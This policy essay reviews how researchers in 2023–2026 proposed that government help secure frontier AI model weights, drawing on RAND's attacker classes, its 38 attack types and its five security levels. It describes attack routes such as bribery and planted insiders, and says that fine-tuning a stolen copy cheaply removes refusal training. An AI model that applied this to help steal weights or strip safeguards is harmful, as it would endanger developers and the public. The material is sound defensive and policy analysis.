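# What policy researchers in 2023 and 2024 asked government to do to secure frontier AI model weights

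## What are model weights, and what was government doing about their theft?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 turns an input, like a question, into an answer through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the fixed numbers in those calculations. The weights start out meaningless. During training, computers run the model on an enormous number of examples and adjust the weights slightly each time to bring the outputs closer to what the developer (the company training the model) wants. By the end, what the model has learned is stored in a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers keep the files for their best models to themselves and let customers use the models over the internet. Copying data out of an organisation's systems without permission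 is called exfiltration.

In 2023 and 2024 a handful of mostly American organisations studied how to prevent the theft of model weights and how government could help. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a book-length study of how developers could protect their weights. The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also in Washington, works on defence and foreign policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research group at Georgetown University. Gladstone AI is a private company that the State Department commissioned to write an action plan on the security risks of advanced AI.

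Policy researchers were mainly concerned with frontier models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines these as models that match or exceed the most capable ones at the time of their development, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances.

### What a thief gets

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. In 2024, RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of use.

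Building an equivalent model from scratch takes computing power, training data and extensive technical know-how. According to RAND, someone who has stolen the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, which specifies where each number goes in the arithmetic. The architecture may not be much of an obstacle, since a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. In practice, then, the thief mainly needs computing power. The largest models require more than a home machine can provide, but running them takes far less than training them.

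Both training figures are now old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. The cost of a training run also excludes most of what a developer spends beforehand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs for models it released. The rest paid for experiments, data generation and other research, and anyone who steals the weights benefits from that spending too.

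If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns the methods can repeat the result for a fraction of the cost, even without the weights. RAND has since published a separate report on protecting this kind of knowledge. According to that report, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

One reason to concentrate on weights is that they are easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. An architecture is a small amount of information that many employees need to know and an engineer can memorise. Much training data comes from public sources. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to spot or block, and RAND observed that most people who work with a model never need to read the whole weights file. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's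 chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent "almost half" of his time thinking about how to protect the weights.

Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. Caleb Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from CNAS to a federal agency, explained that a developer hosting a model on its own computers can filter harmful requests, restrict outputs, watch for misuse and cut off a user's access. These controls don't apply when a thief runs the model on other machines.

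Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, usually by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples. This changes the weights, so a stolen copy keeps the training, but Withers noted that fine-tuning has largely failed to remove the underlying abilities. Someone with the weights can easily and cheaply reverse the refusal training by fine-tuning the model again. They can also add abilities. Withers worried that a state with data on software exploits that nobody else has could use it to turn a general model into a better hacking tool.

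Withers was writing about weights that developers publish on purpose, but the same mechanism works for anyone who has the file, however they got it. Users can also get around the safeguards on hosted models with "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse. A provider can detect these users and block them, but nobody can do that for a copy on someone else's computers, or recall the copy.

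### Private weights and published ones

Many developers, including Meta and Mistral, have published the weights of capable models for anyone to download, and the practice is still common. According to Stanford HAI's yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released through a programming interface, and unrestricted publication of the weights was the next most common release method.

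RAND left published models out of its study because securing any particular copy of a model has no value once the model is public. It treated the decision to publish as a separate one, which should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. Proposals about theft therefore apply to developers that have already decided to keep their weights private.

The US government examined the publication of weights separately from their theft. On instructions from President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked for public comments in February 2024 and received 332. Its report that July, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on publishing weights or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor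 the risks and keep the option to restrict publication.

In practice this meant three steps. Government would collect evidence, including tests of private models, whose abilities are a fair guide to those of later published models. It would compare that evidence with thresholds set in advance for each risk. When a risk crossed its threshold, government would act, and could go as far as requiring a licence before release or prohibiting publication. NTIA said the government did not yet have the capacity to do much of this. It also acknowledged that proof of a dangerous ability may arrive only after someone has built or released a model that has it.

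In his comment to NTIA, Withers was more worried about publication. He acknowledged that it lets outside researchers study a model's inner workings and lets customers adapt the model and run it on their own machines. But he argued that published weights undercut American export controls on AI chips. Those controls are meant to make it hard for China to train powerful models, and a Chinese laboratory that can download such a model does not need to train one. He suggested encouraging the spread of American models that are about level with Chinese ones, or slightly ahead, and discouraging the spread of the most advanced. The export-control argument applies at least as strongly to theft, since a thief would presumably target the most advanced model.

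Supporters of open models doubted that guarding weights achieves much. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat it was "too late", because the open-source community was catching up quickly and people already knew how to train models. A policy brief by researchers at Stanford and Princeton argued that there was quite limited evidence that open models added risk beyond that of private models and older technologies. Heather Frase of CSET said that open models differ from ordinary open-source software in who is likely to be harmed. A flaw in an open operating system is most likely to hurt the people who installed it, whereas a misused model is likely to hurt third parties, such as the targets of a deepfake scam. Clinton agreed with supporters of open models that the open models of 2023 did not pose the risks that most concerned Anthropic.

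The strength of Falcon's objection depends on the lag between the best private models and published models of the same ability, which people can measure. If the lag is a few weeks, preventing a theft delays the thief by only that long, but if it is years, theft provides a model the thief could not have got otherwise. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway" and wanted government to track it. Withers expected it to lengthen because training costs were heading past $1 billion and developers were growing more secretive about their methods and data. One example in his favor was the French company Mistral, which had published its earlier flagship models but kept the weights of Mistral Large private.

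### What Washington had asked of developers

The government's interest in model theft predates most of the research. In May 2023 the White House called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, then held another meeting on cybersecurity threats at the companies' request, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Senior officials, including the head of the National Security Agency, were warning that China might try to steal leading companies' models. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that the government had by then briefed the leading laboratories on cybersecurity.

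On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments. The third, as set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to invest in cybersecurity and in defences against insider threats (theft, leaks or sabotage by people with authorised access) to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The companies promised to give access to the weights only to people whose jobs require it, to run a programme for detecting insider threats, and to store and use the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

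On a close reading, this promise is modest. The insider programme only had to match the protection a company already gave its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", a commercial standard that may fall well short of what it takes to stop a foreign intelligence service. Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than any already released, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so they did not cover the weights of GPT-4 itself. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

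The companies' voluntary commitments carried no penalty for falling short and included no mechanism for checking compliance. The White House presented them as a first step towards binding obligations, and Paul Scharre, director of studies at CNAS, took the same view in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Two years later Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, went looking for public evidence that the signatories, 16 by then with Apple, had kept their word. They broke the commitment on weights into three yes-or-no questions, about cybersecurity practices, insider threat detection and limits on access, and searched company documents up to the end of 2024. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two out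 of three, and Anthropic was the only company to mention an insider risk programme. The average was 17 percent, the lowest for any of the eight commitments. (The paper also prints 22.9 percent in one place, but the company scores fit the lower number.)

These scores measure disclosure and are weak evidence of how good the security was. The companies had not promised to publish their security practices, they have sound reasons not to describe their defences in detail, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. But the study does show that an outsider could not tell whether most of the companies had done what they said.

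President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), briefly imposed a reporting duty on AI companies under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The duty applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Those companies had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about "the ownership and possession of the model weights", "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights", and how they protected the training process against sophisticated threats.

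Until the Commerce Department set different criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order's definition of a dual-use model also required "at least tens of billions of parameters", the numbers a model learns in training. Size is an imperfect measure of danger, however, and within nine months NTIA cited a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that beat an older one with 70 billion on several tests.

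The order required developers to report how they protected their weights, but it set no minimum level of protection. A company with weak security could comply by describing it accurately. Still, the reports would have given officials information about developers' security that no outsider had. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), to write the reporting duty into the department's regulations.

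President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, along with many other orders and actions (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Wang and colleagues point out that the companies' voluntary commitments stayed in place. In June 2026, another order on frontier models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed officials to design a voluntary framework. Participating developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, on terms that include cybersecurity and insider-risk protections.

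## What would it take to stop a state from stealing model weights?

Officials who are told how a developer protects its model weights need a way to judge which attackers those protections would stop. RAND published an interim report on this problem in October 2023 that, according to VentureBeat, identified about 40 ways of attacking a developer to get at its weights. The final study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, May 2024), divided attackers into five classes, listed 38 kinds of attack, and estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each kind. It also described five levels of protection to match the five classes.

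### How RAND reached its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. Six worked on information security in government national security jobs, six came from the security industry, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND also drew on academic papers, government documents, commercial security reports and news coverage.

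Nevo and colleagues usually listed an attack only if there was evidence that someone had carried it out successfully against a real system. The exceptions were new kinds of attack that most of the experts who commented thought likely, including several specific to AI, and a few advanced attacks that several experts said had happened but for which there was no public evidence.

The experts then scored each attack from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The scores divide the chance that a single operation succeeds into bands of 20 percentage points, from at most 20 percent for a 1 to above 80 percent for a 5. An attack only had to bring the thief closer to the weights to count as a success, since a real theft would usually combine several attacks. The experts assumed that the target had the security of an average technology company, plus whatever specific defence the attack was meant to defeat.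 RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could argue in person.

The scores are less exact than they look, because most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The researchers therefore settled on what they called a "center of mass" of opinion. The experts also agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the estimates for states, which matter most to government, rest partly on testimony that outsiders cannot check.

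### Five classes of attacker

RAND called its classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defined each one by the people, time and money behind an operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
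| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people skilled in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

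RAND put insiders and criminal groups together in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar level of investment. An insider has far fewer resources than a criminal group but starts with access to the company's systems.

The budgets cover only the operation itself. States have also built up tools and access over years, and they can reuse the tools against many targets, so an attack may cost them much less than it would a newcomer. They can also give their operatives legal cover and intercept communications.

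These classes describe operations, and the same country can run operations in more than one class. According to Nevo and colleagues, the leading cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of top priorities. Which class a developer faces depends on how badly a foreign government wants its weights, and the developer may have no way of knowing that. Most of RAND's analysis also assumes that the attacker is a foreign state acting in secret. Weights would be much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

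### Thirty-eight ways to attack

RAND sorted the attacks into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing login credentials, breaking the system that checks those credentials, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a poorly guarded extra copy of the weights. The other five are exploiting weaknesses specific to AI systems, breaking into isolated networks, gaining physical access, compromising suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. Defending against one category does little to stop the others, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an engineer who takes a bribe.

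Criminals could carry out many of the attacks on the list. RAND gave OC3 attackers a 60 to 80 percent chance of success with bribery, and even an amateur had roughly even odds of making progress by deceiving an employee. But states are much more capable across the full range of attacks. OC3 attackers got the top score on 2 of the 38 attacks, while OC4 attackers got it on 9 and OC5 attackers on 20. The scores assume the target is an average technology company, so they do not show how a leading AI developer with better security would fare.

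RAND judged eight attacks likely infeasible for anyone below OC4. They include placing a trained agent in a company as a job applicant, gaining a hold over the company through investments or grants, hiding a weakness in a security product, and picking up signals that leak from electronic equipment. One of RAND's examples of a planted agent is Kim Philby, who rose through British intelligence while working for the Soviet Union. RAND scored a ninth attack, a military takeover of the site, as infeasible even at OC4. "Feasible" means only a better than 20 percent chance, and five of the eight attacks get no higher than 40 percent at OC4. Still, a company that prepares only for criminals has little reason to consider any of the eight.

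### Five levels of protection

Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes what a developer needs to defend against attackers in the operational capacity class of the same number. The researchers assigned each measure to the lowest level at which attackers had a realistic chance of succeeding with the attack it guards against, then adjusted the assignments with the experts. Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND said the lists were a guide for security teams, not a standard for checking compliance.

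SL1 is ordinary good practice: the developer encrypts the weights, requires two-factor login for sensitive accounts, and installs software updates within about two weeks. SL2 applies industry best practice more thoroughly. The developer keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, requires staff who work with them to log in with physical security keys, and has an accredited outside firm test the system.

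At SL3, security starts to change researchers' daily work. Even authorised staff can no longer open the weights file directly. They work either through a restricted interface, which might run the model and return only its output, or in an isolated room from which they cannot remove storage devices. No more than 20 people can copy the weights. RAND noted that many existing practices would break these rules, including the use of popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings, which needs full access to the weights.

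SL3 also calls for two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. SL4 calls for four layers and SL5 for eight, because states can have large stocks of "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the software's maker, any of which might defeat a layer.

At SL4, RAND no longer trusted software or general-purpose hardware for the most critical protections. The developer physically limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and routes every outside connection through simple, specialised hardware. The security team has about 100 people. SL4 also includes confidential computing, in which a processor decrypts data only inside a sealed area and runs only approved code there, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step.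 However, it was not ready for large-scale use in mid-2024, and the versions for AI chips did not protect against physical tampering.

RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4, which requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. This is a problem for developers that depend on a cloud partner. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, its technology partner, which meant that a thief could target either company.

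SL5 allows two ways of storing weights. One is a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 gigabytes of data may leave each month by any route. The other is a sealed device that can run the model and fine-tune it but has no way to output the weights. Organisations already use similar devices, called hardware security modules, to guard important encryption keys, but RAND knew of none for AI models. SL5 also calls for armed guards at the site and a ban on anyone working with the system alone.

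RAND defined SL5, the top level of its scale, more cautiously than SL4. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

### Why SL4 limits the speed of the connection

An output limit slows the copying of weights, which gives the security team more time to notice a theft. Suppose that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. (This size and the connection speeds here are illustrative.) At 1 gigabit per second, an intruder could copy them overnight, in about 4.4 hours. At 10 megabits per second, copying them would take about 18.5 days.

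RAND envisioned much slower connections. Its example of an SL4 limit was a total output per year of 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second, so a full copy would take 20 years. The limit has to be physical, such as a cable that cannot carry data any faster, because an intruder who controls the server could switch off a software limit.

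A thief may not need a full copy, though. Models often still work well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, which makes the file much smaller, and part of a model might be dangerous on its own. RAND advised developers to set limits on the assumption that the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of their real size. At 100 gigabytes a year, a thief could then take the useful part of this model within two years, so the limit would have to be tighter. RAND said that setting the right limit needed more research, and that the approach might fail if much smaller models became dangerous.

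The same limit applies to the model's answers to users. A limit of 25 kilobits per second allows roughly 500 English words per second, which is plenty for one machine but far too little for a large data centre with millions of customers. RAND let developers draw the protected boundary around either a single machine or a whole data centre. Many small boundaries leave more room for legitimate use, but an intruder who gets into several machines could then copy a different part of the weights from each. The experts had a heated debate about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate users.

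### What a company could not supply alone

RAND wrote its recommendations for developers. It noted that governments could do more to support the security of frontier models, but left that outside the study's scope. RAND later published *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*.

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that carrying out all its measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". The obstacle was a lack of suitable products. RAND left out any measure that depended on novel research, but it did not think that off-the-shelf products and standard practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Developing and installing what was missing might take around five years, and RAND thought it unclear whether this would happen unless somebody asked for it.

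RAND's detailed lists show where a company would need outside help, including information that government holds. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the United States requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, its most sensitive classified material. Some of the specifications are public, but RAND told developers to consult the government for the full set. RAND also warned that the published standard for tamper-proof casings might not be enough for the sealed devices, and recommended getting advice from national security agencies.

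Suppliers are another difficulty. At SL5, a developer either builds its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source. RAND gave the national security community as an example of such a source, and suggested that it could also provide a short list of trusted hardware manufacturers. A company can inspect the equipment it buys but is poorly placed to know which manufacturers a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated.

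People with the necessary experience are also scarce. An SL4 security team includes at least ten people with hands-on experience of capable states' operations, in both attack and defence, and much of that experience is probably in government. RAND also wanted outside testers who had dealt with foreign intelligence services, and counterintelligence agencies to help monitor staff with direct access to the weights.

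But government could not fill every gap. The sealed devices need new hardware, and some of the hardest measures depend on a company's management. At SL4, for example, the security team can veto product decisions, and the company consistently puts preventing leaks ahead of speed and flexibility.

Developers could also do much of what RAND considered urgent in 2024 themselves. RAND recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, making them harder to copy through the interfaces staff use, and hiring skilled outsiders to test the defences. Nevo and colleagues thought developers could do most of this within about a year if they prioritised it, and reported that frontier developers had not yet fully done it.

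### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was already enough to stop every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation.

Either view, if correct, would weaken the case for government help with SL5. If SL3 is enough, developers can mostly protect themselves. If nothing works against OC5, public spending on SL5 would add little protection against the most determined states, and government might do better to prepare for the consequences of theft. The case for help is strongest if states can get past SL3 but would struggle with SL5.

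RAND's evidence supports the first half of that claim better than the second. The study cites serious breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft. Nobody had built an SL5 system for frontier models, so there was no record of how one performs. But imperfect protection can still be useful. If the leading states can run only a handful of OC5 operations, forcing them to use one to steal a model means they must give up something else.

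Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless developers reduced the number drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND suggested that better interfaces could ease the conflict by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it. In general, the most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture.

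The experts agreed more about insiders, whom they generally saw as a significant risk that deserved serious effort, including in attacks that look like ordinary hacking. Many also independently stressed the importance of modern, well-run basic infrastructure, because a security team cannot control or monitor systems it cannot see.

### What RAND changed later

In August 2026 RAND revised its most pessimistic conclusion for sites that only run trained models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for such sites at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. For the most critical components it relies on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a component behaves as specified. According to RAND, organisations can build these sites now with proven technology.

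The new conclusion is compatible with the old one because the sites do without much of what made SL5 so difficult in 2024. They have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight restrictions on physical access. RAND recommended them for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledged that these constraints limit their general use. They also don't protect weights during training, when researchers need much more flexible access. RAND urged interested organisations to start on detailed designs and prototypes, so the claim that SL5 is achievable has not yet been tested in practice. Outside RAND, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have begun to turn the level into a standard for AI data centres.

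RAND also applied its framework to the methods that developers use to build models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, listed 44 ways these methods could leak and defined five levels of protection against the same five classes of attacker. Limiting connection speeds does little to protect them, because an employee can give away an important idea in a short conversation or by leaving it visible on a screen. The main defence is to divide up the knowledge so that few people have all of it.

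This kind of secrecy intrudes more on daily work than protecting a file does. At the top two levels, a developer might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication and vet them to government standards. As with weights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought some of these measures might be impossible without government help. They did not expect every developer to go so far, and suggested that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods if it thought the weights were the likelier target. Protecting the methods still requires securing the weights adequately, since a thief can work out some of the methods by studying a stolen model.

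## Why did researchers think companies would not do enough alone?

Meeting RAND's higher security levels is very expensive and slows down a developer's research. Policy researchers doubted that companies would do it without help or pressure from government, for three reasons. Most of the harm from a theft falls on people outside the company, a company that slows down to protect itself falls behind its rivals, and stopping a foreign state takes knowledge and powers that only states have.

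### Who pays for a theft

When someone steals a model's weights, the developer loses some of its commercial lead. If the thief then uses the model to break into computer systems or help make a weapon, most of the victims have no connection to the developer. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it because each company weighs its spending against its own losses. RAND noted in 2024 that companies already had a commercial reason to secure their models, and that risks to national security added a public one. In early 2025 IFP, in the last part of its series *Compute in America*, called the industry's underinvestment in security "a significant market failure".

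Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance a foreign state will steal a developer's weights next year, and that $500 million of extra protection would cut the chance to 2 percent. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion. The protection would reduce the developer's expected loss from $200 million to $40 million, a saving of only $160 million, so the developer has no commercial reason to buy it. But the total expected loss, including everyone else's, would fall by $1.76 billion, more than three times what the protection costs. Government would have to pay at least $340 million before the developer found it worth paying the rest.

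The result depends on the protection working. If the $500 million cut the chance of theft only from 10 percent to 9, the total saving would be $220 million, and the money would be better spent elsewhere. If RAND's most pessimistic experts are right about OC5 attackers, SL5 may also reduce the risk too little to justify its cost.

The developer's loss from a theft also shrinks over time, because a stolen model loses commercial value as newer models overtake it. But someone can still use it to harm the public after the developer has moved on to a better model. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's study, discussed this difference on the 80,000 Hours podcast, in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), and was most concerned that someone would use a stolen model to "do something terrible".

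Opponents of regulation argue that onerous rules are unnecessary because companies already want to avoid Chinese domination and technical catastrophes. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold summarises and disputes this argument in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). The argument has some force. In the example, a developer that stood to lose more than $6.25 billion would buy the protection for its own sake, and a company whose main assets are a few models could plausibly lose that much.

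However, the developer's loss depends on who steals the weights. A competitor who sells access to a copy takes away customers, but an intelligence service that uses a copy in secret may cost the developer very little. Developers therefore probably have the least commercial incentive to guard against the attackers that governments worry about most. Arnold's own explanation was that developers still operate as commercial ventures even though rival intelligence services already target them as strategic sites.

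Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and then ran Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) guessed that commercial incentives might be enough to get companies to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5.

### Losing ground to rivals

A company might want better protection for its own sake but hesitate to pay for it alone. IFP described American developers as racing to build more powerful models, so a company that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind. Ladish called this a "tragedy of the commons", in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

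This problem can arise even if a theft harms only the developer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that buying the $500 million protection would reduce each of two rival developers' own expected losses by $800 million. Either developer would buy it if there were no competitor. But the protection also delays new models, so if only one developer buys it, $600 million of profit moves to the other. The table shows how one developer fares in each case, compared with neither buying protection.

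| | Rival buys protection | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer buys protection** | Gains $300 million | Loses $300 million |
| **Developer does not** | Gains $600 million | No change |

The developer makes more money without the protection, whether or not its rival buys it. The rival faces the same choice, so neither company buys it, although they would both be $300 million better off if both did. A rule requiring both to buy the protection would therefore make each of them richer.

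How well this describes real developers depends on how much money and time security takes, and there is little evidence on that. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but said that this was not a well-calibrated estimate. Lost time may matter more than money. The essay *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that security strong enough to stop a state will slow down research "a lot", including safety research. That fits RAND's account of how SL3 and above would change researchers' daily work.

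But the race has not stopped developers from spending more on security. Ladish recalled that in 2022 he was one of two people on Anthropic's security team, both part-time. By February 2024 the team had a few dozen people and was due to double soon. Even after doubling, it might have been smaller than the team of about 100 that RAND expects at SL4.

Ladish also pointed out that a few conscientious companies would not solve the problem, because others would remain vulnerable. If several developers have models of similar ability, a thief can target the one with the worst security, and the public gains little from the others' spending on security. A common rule for American developers would help, but it would not remove the pressure from Chinese developers, who could catch up while the Americans slowed down.

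### What states can do that companies cannot

More money would not help much if companies did not know how to stop a state from stealing model weights. IFP thought private companies generally lacked the expertise to defend against the most sophisticated attackers and needed help from American intelligence agencies. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes a similar argument about the models that developers are still building and testing, which are often their most advanced.

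States have ways of finding software flaws that no company can match. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Chinese regulations require any researcher or organisation with a presence in China to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its hackers. The regulations also severely punish people who share the information with almost anyone else. Nevo did not know how many unpublished flaws this had given China, but suggested dozens or hundreds. A capable attacker can also hack the channels that researchers use to report flaws to software makers, and learn of new ones before anyone fixes them.

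Ladish was more concerned with how a company would know whether its defences were good enough. Companies usually find out by hiring people to attack them, a practice called security red-teaming. But Ladish argued that state hackers are much better than the best commercial testers and can use methods that are illegal for testers, such as planting a spy on the staff or breaking into a supplier. Hiring laws also limit how closely a company can screen job applicants, while government has long experience of vetting and counter-espionage.

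Nevo called the software and hardware that developers use for machine learning "shockingly insecure" and blamed the industry's rush to market. Nobody usually audits the built-in software of AI chips, and some essential tools come with a warning that they are not meant for secure environments. Developers and their suppliers could fix much of this without government help, so these weaknesses are better evidence that companies underinvest in security than that they lack the necessary powers.

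One objection to relying on government help is that governments have failed to protect their own secrets. Ladish described how Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter by first breaking into less secure contractors. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the fighter's intellectual property. Chinese hackers also took 22 million records from the Office of Personnel Management, which held the forms people fill in to get a security clearance. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, hackers tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in a software update that 18,000 organisations installed. According to Nevo, they then chose more than 200 of these organisations to exploit, including the Pentagon and Microsoft, and went undetected for about 14 months.

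Government help has a mixed record too. RAND cited a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt US critical infrastructure, and concluded that the requirements and resources these sectors get are not enough to keep foreign states out consistently.

These failures are a good argument against handing the whole problem to government, and Ladish did not want to do that. He thought that government had the best attackers but that the best defenders worked at companies such as Google and Microsoft, which can pay them more. AI companies also understand their own systems better. He therefore favoured a partnership, though he worried that it could give government exclusive control of a very powerful technology. On this evidence, government has no general advantage in keeping secrets and is most useful for tasks it does better than companies, such as testing defences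 with the methods a state would use to attack them.

### What thieves and leakers have taken

If states can defeat commercial security, they may already have stolen frontier weights. The best-known public incidents involve something else.

RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model of its day, and arguably a second. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA language model with approved researchers, and someone soon posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

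Both leaks show that weights are only as safe as the least careful organisation that has a copy. Neither leak required a break-in or had any known connection to a state. A company may also lose little from a leak. Meta went on to publish the weights of later models itself, which suggests that the LLaMA leak had done it little commercial harm.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, says that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about its technology. The reported loss did not include model weights. The public did not hear about the intrusion until July 2024, so a lack of public reports does not mean that nothing has happened. The essay also describes an incident in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reportedly gained use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, but not necessarily its weights, through access that the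 company had given to a contractor.

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom prosecutors charged in March 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During that time he was secretly negotiating to join one Chinese technology company and founding another. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

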